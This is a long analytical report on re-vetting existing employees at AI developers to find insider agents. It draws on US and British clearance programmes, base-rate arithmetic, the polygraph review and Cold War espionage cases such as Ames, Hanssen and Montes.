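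The government has almost stopped conducting routine reinvestigations. DCSA told contractors in its *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026) that it would no longer conduct them, and at the end of June 2026 it ended them for everyone else, with a few exceptions. Agencies scheduled 7,716 reinvestigations in the first three months of 2025 and 73 in the spring of 2026. Contractors must instead submit a new questionnaire and newly signed releases every five years, whatever their clearance level. For people with Secret clearances, that is twice as often as before.

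### Enrolment, alerts and time gained

By June 2026, agencies had enrolled 78% of the vetted federal workforce in continuous vetting. The Performance Accountability Council still rated its progress on managing risk as "Poor", the second-lowest of five grades, because delayed improvements were limiting what continuous vetting could do.

Figures for alerts are harder to interpret because the Department of Homeland Security and DCSA are evidently counting different things. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 alerts in one quarter. DCSA vets far more people, yet the chart of its quarterly alerts in the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) has a scale that stops at 180,000. Homeland Security may be including raw database matches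 that DCSA discards before it counts. Homeland Security rated 92% of its alerts as low risk, 6% as medium and 2% as high, and took 13 days on average to review them.

*Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, another article on the job board, puts DCSA's rate at about 1.13 new actionable alerts per quarter for every hundred people enrolled. This is a rough estimate because the council's chart gives no exact numbers. At the same rate, an AI developer with 2,000 employees would receive about 23 such alerts a quarter. The rate may not apply, however, because the developer's employees differ from soldiers and civil servants in age and pay, and the company could not search the same records.

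Sorting the alerts takes a lot of work. CIA officials told GAO that fewer than 1% of the alerts from one criminal records check were relevant to their staff, and that by April 2021 they had closed only about a quarter of all the alerts they had received. DCSA's pending follow-up investigations from alerts rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter of 2026, adding to the queue that new applicants wait in. Jamison reports that, according to a security executive at the contractor ManTech, unresolved alerts had also stopped some existing employees from moving to new positions.

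The main benefit DCSA claims for continuous vetting is that it finds problems sooner. In October 2021, DCSA said it was finding them 7 years and 1 month before the next reinvestigation for people with Secret clearances, and 2 years and 7 months before it for people with Top Secret clearances. *All DOD clearance holders enrolled in continuous vetting program* (Bertuca, 2021) gives the example of an arrest warrant that DCSA validated five and a half years early.

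These gains come mostly from checking more often, and any programme that checked records monthly would achieve something similar. If problems arose evenly over a five-year cycle and each triggered an immediate alert, the average gain would be two and a half years, which is almost exactly DCSA's figure for Top Secret. The same reasoning gives five years for Secret, but DCSA's figure is well above that, perhaps because many of the people concerned were young service members who got into trouble soon after their first investigation.

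In the same 2021 figures, DCSA counted 44,000 valid alerts, and 19,000 of them (43%) concerned something nobody had reported. This is better evidence that the checks help, since self-reporting was missing a good deal.

It is much less clear how often an alert leads to action. The council's regular metrics do not include how many clearances agencies suspend or revoke after an alert. In 2017, GAO recommended that ODNI develop measures of whether continuous evaluation works, but ODNI had not done so four years later. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) also found significant reliability problems in the government's clearance data.

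Automated checks also leave out the interviews that investigators used to conduct periodically about Top Secret holders. An agent who pays their bills and stays out of court may never trigger an alert. The full version of Trusted Workforce 2.0 keeps some fieldwork, at set times or after particular events, but the council does not expect national security staff to move to it until fiscal year 2028.

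### Aftercare in Britain

Britain gives the people around a clearance holder a larger role. UK Security Vetting, the government's central vetting body, normally reviews a Security Check clearance every ten years and Developed Vetting, the more intrusive level, every seven. Between reviews, under a system called aftercare, clearance holders must report changes such as a new partner or serious money trouble, and line managers must pass on concerns. For Developed Vetting, the holder and their manager also complete a security appraisal each year.

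A manager may notice heavy drinking or a growing grievance long before either appears in a database. An AI developer could introduce annual appraisals next month without access to government records. But appraisals work badly if the manager barely knows the employee, which is common in a company that has doubled within a year. A manager may also hesitate to report an engineer whose work the team depends on.

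### Law, records, consent and appeal

An AI developer could write a questionnaire much like Standard Form 86 in a week, but it could not as easily copy the powers behind the form. Presidential orders and a federal statute authorise the government's checks, and DCSA can draw on criminal, terrorism and travel records that private employers cannot freely search. Even so, the government has found the computer systems difficult to build. Czyz (2026), in *Personnel Vetting*, told Congress that the Pentagon had expected to finish its main vetting system in 2019 and now aimed for the 2027 fiscal year. The Pentagon had spent $2.4 billion on that system and the older ones by the end of fiscal 2024, and projected spending another $2.2 billion by 2031.

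ODNI tells cleared people that they can opt out of continuous evaluation, but that their agency will then be unable to revalidate their eligibility. Asking for consent works because refusing has this consequence. The government can set those terms because nobody has a right to a clearance. An employee who never needed a clearance to do their job is in a stronger position to object when their employer introduces a similar condition five years into the job.

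People who stand to lose a clearance can contest the decision. Executive Order 12968 entitles them to a written explanation, to the documents behind it as far as national security allows, and to a lawyer at their own expense. They can reply, and then appeal to a panel. Contractors can usually ask for a hearing before an administrative judge. Courts seldom review the substance of a clearance decision, because the Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not do so. In Britain, existing staff and contractors who have exhausted their department's own appeals can go to the independent Security Vetting Appeals Panel, which does not hear cases from job applicants.

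## How many agents a recheck can be expected to find

Suppose a company rechecks all 5,000 of its employees. The number of agents it finds depends partly on how many there are, which is what the company is trying to learn. It can still estimate how many it will find under stated assumptions, and the estimates are usually discouraging.

The calculation needs three inputs. The base rate, *p*, is the share of staff who are agents before the check, including volunteers who have already begun spying. Sensitivity, *s*, is the share of those agents whom the check flags. The false positive rate, *f*, is the share of innocent staff whom it flags.

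Out of the whole workforce, then, the check correctly flags a fraction *ps* and wrongly flags a fraction (1 − *p*)*f*. The share of flagged people who are agents is:

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

### Two worked examples

If 5 of the 5,000 employees are agents, and the check flags 30% of agents and 2% of everyone else, it will flag on average 1.5 agents and about 100 innocent people. Only about 1.5% of the people flagged will be agents, and three or four agents will pass. The starting figures are all assumptions, since nobody has measured them for a background recheck.

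If the company had no agents, the same check would flag 100 people instead of 101, so the length of the list is almost useless for judging whether anyone has infiltrated the company.

If the company checks only the 300 people with the highest access, and one of them is an agent, the check flags about six people, and there is a 30% chance that the agent is among them. Each flagged person has a 4.8% chance of being the agent, about three times as high as before. This improvement comes entirely from assuming one agent in 300 instead of one in 1,000. That may be realistic, since an outside party would want someone with access to the model weights. If agents are no more common in the smaller group, checking fewer people doesn't make each flag more reliable, but the company would at least have time to investigate six people properly.

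### Which input matters most

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumptions | People flagged | Agents among them, on average | Share who are agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 agents in 5,000; check flags 30% of agents and 2% of others | 101 | 1.5 | 1.5% |
| Check flags 60% of agents | 103 | 3 | 2.9% |
| Check flags 1% of others | 51 | 1.5 | 2.9% |
| Check flags 0.2% of others | 11 | 1.5 | 13% |
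| 50 agents in 5,000 | 114 | 15 | 13% |

Doubling the sensitivity raises the proportion of agents among flagged employees about as much as halving the false positive rate. But sensitivity can't exceed 100%, and even if a check flagged all five agents, 95% of the people on the list would be innocent. The base rate matters most because it can vary by a factor of hundreds between groups, and better checking doesn't change it.

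The number of agents found, however, depends on the recheck's sensitivity. Halving the false positive rate spares 50 innocent people an investigation but does not uncover any more agents.

A clean result proves little when sensitivity is low. In the first example, passing the check lowers an employee's chance of being an agent from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,400. In the high-access group, it lowers the chance from 1 in 300 to about 1 in 420. Neither change would justify giving someone more access.

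The company can improve its list by investigating the flagged people a second time. If the second check flags half of the agents and 2% of the innocent people who reach it, about two innocent people and 0.75 of an agent remain on average, so 27% of the final list are agents. But the two checks together find only 15% of all agents. These figures also hold only if the two checks make unrelated mistakes, and a story that satisfies the first investigator may satisfy the second.

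An AI developer could measure some of these inputs. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers report their vetting processes, their insider-risk statistics and the number of people in each access tier (a group of roles ranked by the harm their access would allow). It suggests giving this material to regulators in confidence, since it could help a malicious insider. A developer that kept such records would know how many people it was checking, and could estimate its false positive rate from the number of flagged people it later cleared. It would still have to guess the base rate and the sensitivity.

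### The National Research Council's polygraph review

The same arithmetic is central to the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a scientific review of the polygraph test, which several American agencies give their employees. The machine records heart rate and other bodily responses while someone answers questions, and an examiner judges from them whether the person is lying.

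The review's committee found 57 studies good enough for estimating accuracy. All of them concerned specific incidents, mostly mock crimes, and only four simulated employee screening. Screening is harder because the examiner has no particular event to ask about. A question such as whether someone has ever revealed classified information is so vague that an honest person may not know the true answer.

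A National Research Council committee scored polygraph accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The median in the laboratory data was 0.86. For its main illustration, the committee imagined testing 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and assumed an accuracy of 0.90, which it considered better than real screening could achieve. An agency can make the test stricter or more lenient by changing how strong a response counts as a failure.

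| Result | Strict setting | Lenient setting |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Innocent employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Innocent employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |

The strict setting implicates about 200 innocent employees for each spy it catches. The lenient one classifies more than 99.5% of people correctly, but an agency that passed all 10,000 without testing anybody would classify 99.9% correctly.

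A test that is useful in a criminal inquiry can still fail at screening. The National Research Council considers a weaker test, with an accuracy of 0.80, set to catch half the liars. If half the suspects in a criminal case are guilty, a suspect who fails the test has an 81% chance of being guilty. If one employee in 1,000 is a spy, an employee who fails the same test has a 0.4% chance of being a spy.

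The committee could only put rough bounds on the real base rate. It thought major security threats made up far less than 1% of staff in American security agencies, and noted that the FBI had caught one major spy among perhaps 100,000 agents in its history. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI developers.

Agencies seemed to prefer lenient settings. The Defense Department reported that 290 of 8,784 people tested, about 3%, had shown significant responses or volunteered substantive information. The committee inferred that most of the serious threats who took that test would have passed. This seems right, because by the committee's own figures, about 16% of everyone tested would fail a test strict enough to catch 80% of spies.

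The committee concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate for agencies to rely on in screening employees. It said that if agencies used it anyway, a failed test should lead to further investigation before any action against the employee. The committee was just as worried about people who passed, because officials at several agencies seemed to regard them as cleared. The Energy Department, whose laboratories were the review's main concern, later cut the number of staff subject to polygraphs from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

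A background recheck is a different kind of test from a polygraph, but the committee said its conclusions applied to any procedure of similar accuracy. The recheck's one advantage is that it can turn up something investigators can verify, such as a bank deposit or an undeclared company, whereas the committee knew of no more accurate test to follow a failed polygraph.

### Aldrich Ames at the CIA

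Aldrich Ames had worked full time at the CIA for 23 years when he began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in April 1985. He may have received about $2.5 million, and ten Soviet citizens who secretly worked for the CIA and FBI died because of him. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case and Its Implications* (1994) describes two rounds of routine checks during the nine years before his arrest.

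The first was a polygraph in May 1986, which Ames passed. The FBI re-examined the charts in 1993 and concluded that they showed signs of deception that the CIA had never resolved.

The CIA already had good reason to suspect Ames before the second round. In November 1989 a colleague reported that he seemed to be living beyond his means. An investigator found that Ames had bought a $540,000 house with no mortgage on record, while earning less than $70,000 a year. Treasury records showed three large cash transactions. The investigator then left for a two-month training course, and nobody took over his work.

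The CIA waited for Ames's five-yearly recheck in 1991 to avoid alerting him. Several colleagues mentioned his money to the investigators. One said he wouldn't be surprised if Ames turned out to be a spy, then withdrew the remark. The security officer who assessed the file decided it had no bearing on counterintelligence. Ames's polygraph began on the day the background investigation finished, and the examiner had not seen the results. Four days later, a second examiner passed him.

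An officer in Colombia then reported, based on very limited information, that the family of Ames's wife was well off, as Ames had claimed. By the autumn the CIA had put its inquiry on hold, partly because of the polygraph result. In the calculation, Ames counts as an agent who was flagged and then cleared.

Investigators found Ames by looking into the damage he had caused. So many of the CIA's Soviet sources had disappeared in 1985 and 1986 that a leak was the most likely explanation. In 1991 a joint CIA and FBI team listed 198 CIA employees who had had access to the betrayed cases, and picked 29 of them, including Ames, for priority attention. In 1992 the team obtained his bank and credit card records, which showed hundreds of thousands of dollars in deposits. Many of the deposits matched the dates of his meetings with a Soviet embassy official. The FBI arrested him in February 1994.

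The team raised the base rate by drawing up these lists. If one of the 198 was the agent, anyone flagged by the assumed check from the first example would have a 7% chance of being that person. If the agent was one of the 29, the chance would be 35%. An AI developer that discovered its weights had been stolen could narrow its search in the same way, provided it had kept complete access logs.

### Robert Hanssen at the FBI

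The FBI had no such logs when it learned in 1986 that the Soviet Union had arrested the bureau's two best sources there. Its document controls were so poor that it could not establish which employees had known about the sources. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, had betrayed both, as had Ames.

Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976, volunteered to Soviet military intelligence in 1979, and spied in three separate periods until 2001. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003), the FBI never gave him a polygraph or asked for a detailed financial disclosure. It reinvestigated him only once in 25 years, in 1996.

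That recheck took place during a break in his spying that lasted from 1991 to 1999. It still raised several red flags, which the FBI has conceded it did not resolve. The investigators had no access to his personnel file, security file or credit reports. They talked mainly to references he had supplied and did not interview him.

Other evidence lay outside the recheck. In 1990 Hanssen's brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, told a supervisor about unexplained cash in Hanssen's home, and the supervisor dismissed it. Hanssen had put thousands of dollars of Soviet money into a savings account in his own name at a bank a block from FBI headquarters. He later searched the FBI's case files for his own name and address to see whether he was under investigation. An audit of the system could have revealed these searches, but the FBI rarely audited it. When technicians caught him trying to install password-breaking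 software, nobody recorded it in his personnel or security file.

In late 2000 the FBI received information that identified Robert Hanssen as a spy, and it arrested him the following February. Before that, it had spent years pursuing an innocent CIA officer, whom it later exonerated, and had sent the Justice Department a report describing him as a damaging Soviet agent. A false positive can therefore do more harm than wasting investigators' time, because a team that believes it has found the agent may stop looking for anyone else.

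### Ana Montes at the Defense Intelligence Agency

Ana Montes, the planted agent at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), agreed to help the Cubans in December 1984, when she was a paralegal at the Justice Department. She traveled secretly to Cuba in March 1985, and the DIA hired her that September.

The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005) shows that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) checked Ana Montes repeatedly. The DIA gave her access to secret material before its own background investigation was complete, relying partly on a favourable FBI investigation from 1980. That result may have been accurate, because she had not yet met the Cubans. By the time the DIA's investigation finished in June 1986, her strong criticism of American policy in Latin America had come up. She replied, as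 many loyal employees would have, that citizens were entitled to disagree with their government, and she kept her clearance.

In her 1991 reinvestigation, five colleagues and supervisors spoke well of her. She admitted giving false information when she first applied. A reviewer had doubts about her honesty, but the lie was six years old and the agency renewed her access. She also passed a polygraph in the early 1990s.

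In April 1996 a colleague reported concerns about her, including her behaviour after Cuba shot down an exile group's aircraft that February. A DIA agent interviewed her and others but could not substantiate the report. Another reinvestigation, completed in March 1997, found nothing of concern. Checks on her finances would not have helped, because she spied out of conviction and lived modestly. She told investigators that she would have refused payment.

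By 1998 American agencies knew that Cuba had an agent somewhere in their intelligence services, and they were trying to identify the agent from a profile. By late 2000 the search had led to Montes. The Pentagon blacked out the decisive steps in the published review but left in a counterintelligence official's remark that "the only reason we caught her is because we got lucky." The FBI arrested her in September 2001. According to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General, she pleaded guilty and received a 25-year sentence.

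### Flags that nobody followed up

Officials checked these three people eight times after they had begun spying, with five background investigations and three polygraphs. None of them lost access as a result.

The three cases are famous because the checks failed. An agent whom a recheck exposes after a year does less damage and attracts no Senate inquiry. A list of the worst failures therefore can't show how often checks succeed, or that their sensitivity is near zero.

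The cases suggest that a recheck can miss an agent either because it finds no evidence or because nobody acts on what it finds. If a recheck finds a warning sign for 60% of agents, and reviewers pursue half of those signs far enough, the sensitivity of the whole process is 30%. With Ames and Hanssen, the failure was mostly in following up the evidence.

The high number of false positives helps explain this. In 1988 a CIA investigator looking into a possible leak from one office had reviewed 90 employees and had ten suspects. He complained of "so many problem personalities" that nobody stood out, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. A reviewer who has seen dozens of flags turn out to be false alarms will tend to expect the same of the next one.

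Repeating a weak check may not help much. If a check catches 30% of agents each time and its mistakes in one round are unrelated to those in the next, five rounds would catch 83% of them. But an investigator who again interviews friendly colleagues and again fails to see the credit report is likely to miss the same agent.

### Deterrence, resignations and early warning

Counting only the agents a recheck catches may understate its value, because it could also influence people it never flags. It might deter an employee from spying, prompt an agent to resign, or reveal a debt or an undeclared foreign tie before anyone exploits it. The evidence for these three effects is uneven.

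Some of the evidence for deterrence comes from spies. Ames said he might not have decided to spy in April 1985 if he had known he would face a polygraph the next year. Hanssen told investigators that he "would never have done it" if he had thought the risk of detection was very great, and said that meaningful financial disclosure was the measure most likely to have deterred him. Both men were explaining their crimes after being caught, and had an interest in blaming lax security.

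Hanssen's conduct is somewhat better evidence than his words. He broke off contact with the KGB, the main Soviet intelligence service, in December 1991, when the Soviet Union was collapsing and he knew the FBI and CIA had begun a new search for a spy. He said he stopped out of guilt, but the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General doubted this and pointed to the increased risk of exposure. But Ames kept spying for two more years, even though the same search team had interviewed him in November 1991.

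Passing a check may embolden an agent. Ames said that passing a polygraph test in 1986 had given him confidence and reduced his anxiety. The National Research Council thought that polygraph screening probably did deter some people, but was struck by the lack of scientific evidence about what makes deterrence work. It also expected the effect to weaken if employees learned that nobody ever failed. If existing employees are already spying when a new programme begins, it can only persuade them to stop.

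There is less evidence that rechecks drive agents out. Ames, Hanssen and Montes all stayed through theirs. The National Research Council treats resignations mainly as a drawback, since loyal employees may leave for fear of a false result. An employer could not easily tell which of those who left were agents. If announcing a recheck drove out all five agents in the first example and 2% of everyone else, 95% of those who left would be innocent. The agents would lose their access but keep whatever they had already copied.

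The case for early warning is stronger, because debts are far more common than espionage and leave better records. Suppose 100 of the 5,000 employees have serious undeclared debts, and a check finds 80% of them while wrongly flagging 2% of the other employees. It would flag 178 people, of whom 80, or 45%, have such debts. DCSA's alerts show that automated checks find problems people have not reported, but nobody has shown how many of those people would otherwise have become agents.

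Hanssen's return to spying in 1999 is the best illustration in the three inquiries of what a recheck might find. He had credit card debt, car and bank loans, and school fees to pay. His mother had given him more than $94,000 in the mid-1990s, but in 1997 she told him she was running out of money. He hoped to get about $100,000 from Moscow. A credit check in 1998 might well have revealed this financial pressure, though he had already spied for years by then, and he said he also went back for the excitement.

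Undeclared ties are harder to find than debts, which credit bureaus record. Montes went to Cuba six months before the DIA hired her, and none of its three background investigations over the next twelve years exposed her connection to Cuban intelligence.

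## What happened when vetting was imposed on people already in post

The cases of Ames, Hanssen and Montes show how a recheck can fail with one person. When an employer imposes a new check on thousands of people at once, nearly all of them are innocent, so the check's effect on innocent people matters too. The American and British governments have both imposed such checks, and usable figures survive from some of their programmes.

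### The American loyalty programme

In September 1945 a clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa defected with evidence that Moscow had spies inside the Canadian government. Elizabeth Bentley, an American courier for Soviet intelligence, soon named dozens of contacts in Washington. President Harry Truman set up a commission on employee loyalty in November 1946, as the Truman Library's *Truman's Loyalty Program* recounts, and ordered a government-wide programme in March 1947.

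The White House's *Executive Order 9835* required a lighter check for existing employees than for newcomers. Investigators looked up newcomers in the files of the FBI, the Civil Service Commission, military intelligence, the police and a congressional committee, and contacted their schools, former employers and references. For existing employees, departments only had to send names to the FBI, which compared them with its records of people suspected of disloyalty. If the FBI found a match, the head of the department decided how much further to investigate.

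An employee accused of disloyalty had a right to written charges, a hearing with a lawyer present, and an appeal. But investigators could withhold the names of their informants, so the employee might not know who had accused them. The government needed "reasonable grounds" to believe an employee was disloyal before removing them.

Time's *Some Were Disloyal* gives the Attorney General's figures from partway through the programme. The government had found 2,110,521 employees loyal, and the FBI had needed to investigate 6,344 others further, or about 0.3%. Of those 6,344, 883 had resigned before facing a loyalty board, and another 44 merely shared a name with a suspect. The boards had decided 1,092 cases and judged 59 people disloyal.

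The final totals appear in the National Security Council's *Security Requirements for Government Employment* (1954), which contains a report by the Civil Service Commission. Between 1947 and 1953, investigators sent the boards reports on 26,236 people. The government removed or refused to hire 560 of them on loyalty grounds, about 2%. Another 6,828, or 26%, resigned or withdrew their applications before a decision. (The Commission did not separate employees from applicants.)

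For every person the government formally rejected, about 12 left voluntarily. Some may have had something serious to hide. Others may have wanted to avoid a public accusation, or may have found another job. The government stopped investigating people when they left, so it never found out why they had left.

The Commission also tried to measure what the lighter check on existing staff had missed. In 1948 and 1949 it took two samples of 10,000 employees each and checked them against its own investigative files, a step the programme had not required for existing staff. It found 40 people whose records justified an FBI investigation. At that rate, the 1,767,188 existing employees outside the samples would have produced another 3,534 cases.

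If we assume that 2% of those cases would also have ended in removal, the extra search would have removed about 71 people. The Commission estimated its own costs at $1 million, or roughly $14,000 per removal, before any FBI investigations. The employees' personal history forms were not in alphabetical order, and nobody knew how many of the people were still in government. The Commission told the National Security Council in 1954 that the search was possible but expensive.

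### The State Department's loyalty board

The State Department was under more suspicion than most agencies, and its loyalty board kept better figures. Conrad Snow's *Report on Loyalty Security Performance* covers the board's work from 1947 to December 1952, when he was its chairman. The board received 745 cases, completed 635, and decided against the employee in 30.

The board made only three of those 30 decisions on grounds of loyalty. In the other 27, it found the employee to be a security risk, which required only a reasonable doubt. Another 51 people left before the board decided their cases, and it had already voted to charge at least 20 of them.

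All three loyalty decisions came after the government lowered the standard of proof. Truman (1951), in *Executive Order 10241*, allowed removal if there was "a reasonable doubt" about a person's loyalty. The board had made no finding of disloyalty in more than three years under the old standard, and Snow says it made these three promptly under the new one. He also suggests that some of the worst cases had been removed separately in 1947, before the loyalty standard applied.

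The change meant that employees whom the board had already cleared could face the same questions again. In February 1950 Senator Joseph McCarthy began accusing the department of harbouring communists, and he eventually named 61 people who worked there then or later. The board had cleared 34 of them before he spoke. It reconsidered the 28 who were still in the department and whose loyalty the FBI had fully investigated, and cleared all but two. A central review board overruled it in the cases of two others, the diplomats John Service and John Carter Vincent.

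The courts later found fault with the programme's treatment of people who had been cleared. Truman's order allowed the central board to review cases in which an agency had recommended dismissal. In *Peters v. Hobby* (1955), the Supreme Court held that the board had exceeded that power by reopening cases that had been decided in the employee's favour. Two years later the Court ruled that the State Department had broken its own rules in dismissing Service, and he got his job back.

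There is little sign that the programme caught spies. Seth Richardson, who chaired the central board, told a Senate committee in 1950 that the investigations had not uncovered a single case of espionage. Yet at least one existing employee was a spy. Judith Coplon, an analyst at the Justice Department, kept her job until the FBI arrested her in March 1949, after American codebreakers had found references to her in Soviet messages. Two juries convicted her, but she never served her sentences because appeal courts objected to the FBI's methods.

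### Cases reopened in 1953

In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower replaced the loyalty programme with Executive Order 10450, *Security Requirements for Government Employment*. Departments now had to be satisfied that employing someone was "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security". A loyal employee could still fail because of heavy drinking, indiscretion or vulnerability to blackmail.

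The new order let people already in sensitive posts stay while investigators examined them. It also required departments to review every case that had gone to a full investigation under Truman's order, and to decide it again if the earlier standard had been weaker, even if the employee had been cleared.

Vetting people already in post created a great deal of work. In December 1953, agencies told the Civil Service Commission that 9,022 old cases still needed review. The count later fell to 4,978, partly because some of the people had left. Agencies had also classed 551,726 posts as sensitive, and 30,975 of the people in them were still waiting for a full investigation.

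A full investigation cost about $230. The basic check of records and written references cost about $5, or $53 if it turned up something that needed follow-up. Inspectors reported that a shortage of money seemed to have affected which posts agencies classed as sensitive. Some agencies started their programmes late because they first had to investigate their own security staff. In the Army, a single case could go through eight levels of review.

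By the end of 1953, after seven months, agencies had dismissed 1,086 people and another 1,400 had resigned with unfavourable information on file. Only 33 of the dismissals followed a hearing. The figures include recent appointees as well as long-serving staff, and the Defense Department had not finished reporting.

Most of these departures had nothing to do with spying or subversion. The Commission printed two different counts, 492 and 429, of people whose files contained information of that kind, and either is less than a fifth of the total. Criminal convictions appeared in 636 files. Another 207 contained information about "sex perversion", the government's usual term for homosexuality. Officials treated homosexuality as a blackmail risk, though making it grounds for dismissal gave blackmailers more to threaten people with.

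Agencies were also unsure what counted as a security case. The Commission asked whether a kitchen helper in a veterans' hospital or an animal attendant at the National Zoo could be a security risk. In *Cole v. Young* (1956), which concerned a food and drug inspector, the Supreme Court held that the law behind the order covered only jobs connected with national security. The government had been using the law's exceptional powers on people in other jobs too.

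The Truman Library gives an estimate of 2,700 dismissals and 12,000 resignations from 1947 to 1956, among more than five million people screened. That is about one dismissal for every 1,900 people. The library also describes a wider chilling effect on federal employees, which is plausible but much harder to measure than the departures.

### Oppenheimer's hearing

The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer ran the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos that designed the first atomic bombs. He had many communist friends and relatives before the war, and in 1943 he gave security officers a false account of an approach made on behalf of the Soviet Union. The Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the nuclear programme after the war, reviewed his FBI file in 1947 and cleared him.

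In November 1953 William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that J. Robert Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. The Atomic Energy Commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance that December, though he was by then only an occasional consultant. A three-member board heard the case in April and May 1954.

The board found that Oppenheimer was loyal and had been discreet with secrets. It still voted two to one against restoring his clearance, because it could not conclude that doing so would be, in the words of Eisenhower's order, "clearly consistent" with the country's security. The commission agreed by four votes to one in June, a day before his contract was due to run out.

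Ward Evans, the dissenting board member, objected that the government had known nearly all of the evidence against Oppenheimer when it cleared him in 1947. The main addition was Oppenheimer's opposition in 1949 to developing the hydrogen bomb, advice he had given as part of his job. In 2022 the Energy Secretary, Jennifer Granholm, voided the 1954 decision and said the commission had failed to follow its own rules.

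Oppenheimer had powerful enemies, so his case had political motives that an ordinary review would lack. But it shows what can happen when an employer raises its standard without deciding how to treat facts it has already accepted. Oppenheimer could not change his record from the 1930s, and his later years of service did not save his clearance.

### Positive vetting in Britain

British ministers took up the problem after the Ottawa defection exposed Alan Nunn May, a physicist in Britain's wartime nuclear programme. He was convicted in May 1946 of passing secrets to the Soviet Union. *Britain's Cold War Security Purge* (Hennessy and Brownfeld, 1982) dates the first meeting of the relevant Cabinet committee to 16 June 1947, less than three months after Truman's order. In 1948 the government announced that it would remove communists and fascists from secret work.

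At that stage, officials vetted people mainly by asking MI5, the security service, whether its files held anything against them. MI5 had considered Klaus Fuchs several times, a German-born physicist who had worked on the bomb at Los Alamos and then held a senior post at Harwell, Britain's atomic research centre. MI5 had an old German report that he was a communist, but discounted it because it came from the Nazi authorities. American codebreakers led investigators to him in 1949. He confessed in January 1950 and received a 14-year prison sentence.

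Fuchs's exposure persuaded the government to look for evidence of reliability as well as adverse records. Under positive vetting, officials completed a questionnaire and named referees, and investigators interviewed people who knew them. The government began using it in 1951 and announced it in 1952. The diplomats Guy Burgess and Donald Maclean had fled to Moscow in May 1951, and by the time of the announcement the Foreign Office was also under pressure.

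The rule applied to posts that involved top secret work. Officials already in those posts had to undergo vetting however long they had served, but most of the civil service did not. This made the programme much narrower than the American ones, which covered everybody on the payroll.

The only precise figures for serving diplomats come from a written answer in Hansard (1955). The Foreign Office minister Robin Turton told Parliament that the procedure had led to the transfer of four established officers to less sensitive work since the start of 1952. None had resigned, and the government had paid no settlements. Turton refused to name them.

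Turton did not give the number of officers vetted, so a rate can't be calculated. Officers might have been transferred because of drinking or debt, so the four transfers don't mean that vetting found four spies. None of the four resigned, so it was evidently possible to take people off sensitive work without ending their careers.

A week earlier, the Labour MP Richard Crossman had told the House of Commons that the Foreign Office was "too high and mighty" to follow ordinary security rules. Four transfers in nearly four years could support his complaint or mean that there were few problems to find. A ministerial review of security that winter advised departments to pay more attention to what it called character defects, such as drunkenness.

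Positive vetting missed at least one spy who had been in government service before it began. Soviet intelligence photographed John Vassall, an Admiralty clerk, with other men in Moscow and blackmailed him into spying in 1955. Sex between men was then a crime in Britain, so he could not have reported the blackmail without confessing to an offence. He passed positive vetting in 1956, after returning to London to work in naval intelligence, and kept giving the Soviets secrets until his arrest in 1962. Investigators found him with the help of information from Soviet defectors.

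MI5 identified another existing official, John Cairncross of the Treasury, after finding papers in his handwriting in Burgess's flat. He resigned and later confessed to spying for the Soviet Union, though prosecutors never charged him. As with Ames, investigators made more progress by following up a known breach than by checking everyone.

### Polygraphs at the nuclear weapons laboratories

Scientists at the US Energy Department's weapons laboratories already had clearances when the department decided to test them further. By early 1999, American intelligence agencies believed that China had obtained design information about the W-88, a modern nuclear warhead. Suspicion fell on Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born scientist at Los Alamos. The Energy Secretary, Bill Richardson, announced a polygraph programme that spring. Congress wrote a version into law in 1999 and widened it the next year so that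 it could cover more than 20,000 people.

Examiners asked about espionage, sabotage, leaks of classified information and secret foreign contacts, but left out the questions about private life that some agencies ask. Employees who refused the polygraph test could lose access to the programmes it covered. Many employees had worked at the laboratories for decades, and as scientists they were unusually qualified to question the evidence for the test's accuracy.

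An examiner working for the department passed Lee on a polygraph test in December 1998. The FBI reviewed the charts and disagreed, and it concluded that he also failed the test it gave him two months later. Prosecutors charged him with 59 counts of mishandling nuclear data but never with giving it to China. He spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement, before pleading guilty to one count in September 2000. The judge apologised to him for the way the government had treated him.

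Even after the National Research Council's critical review in 2003, the Energy Department at first proposed to keep its polygraph programme unchanged. After senators objected, officials said they would cut it, and a new rule in 2006 ended routine screening for most staff. The rule kept tests for certain intelligence posts, cases with a specific cause for concern and some random checks. That left roughly a tenth of the original number of employees subject to testing.

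These screening tests have not been publicly credited with exposing any spy. They might have produced leads that remain secret, or deterred somebody, but outsiders cannot check either possibility.

The evidence on morale includes strong testimony but little good measurement. At public hearings in 1999, laboratory staff overwhelmingly opposed the tests, and many predicted that good scientists would leave or never apply. People who attend such hearings are not a random sample of employees, and their predictions don't show how many scientists actually left or decided not to apply. In 2000 Asian American academic groups urged scientists not to apply to the laboratories, mainly in protest at the treatment of Lee.

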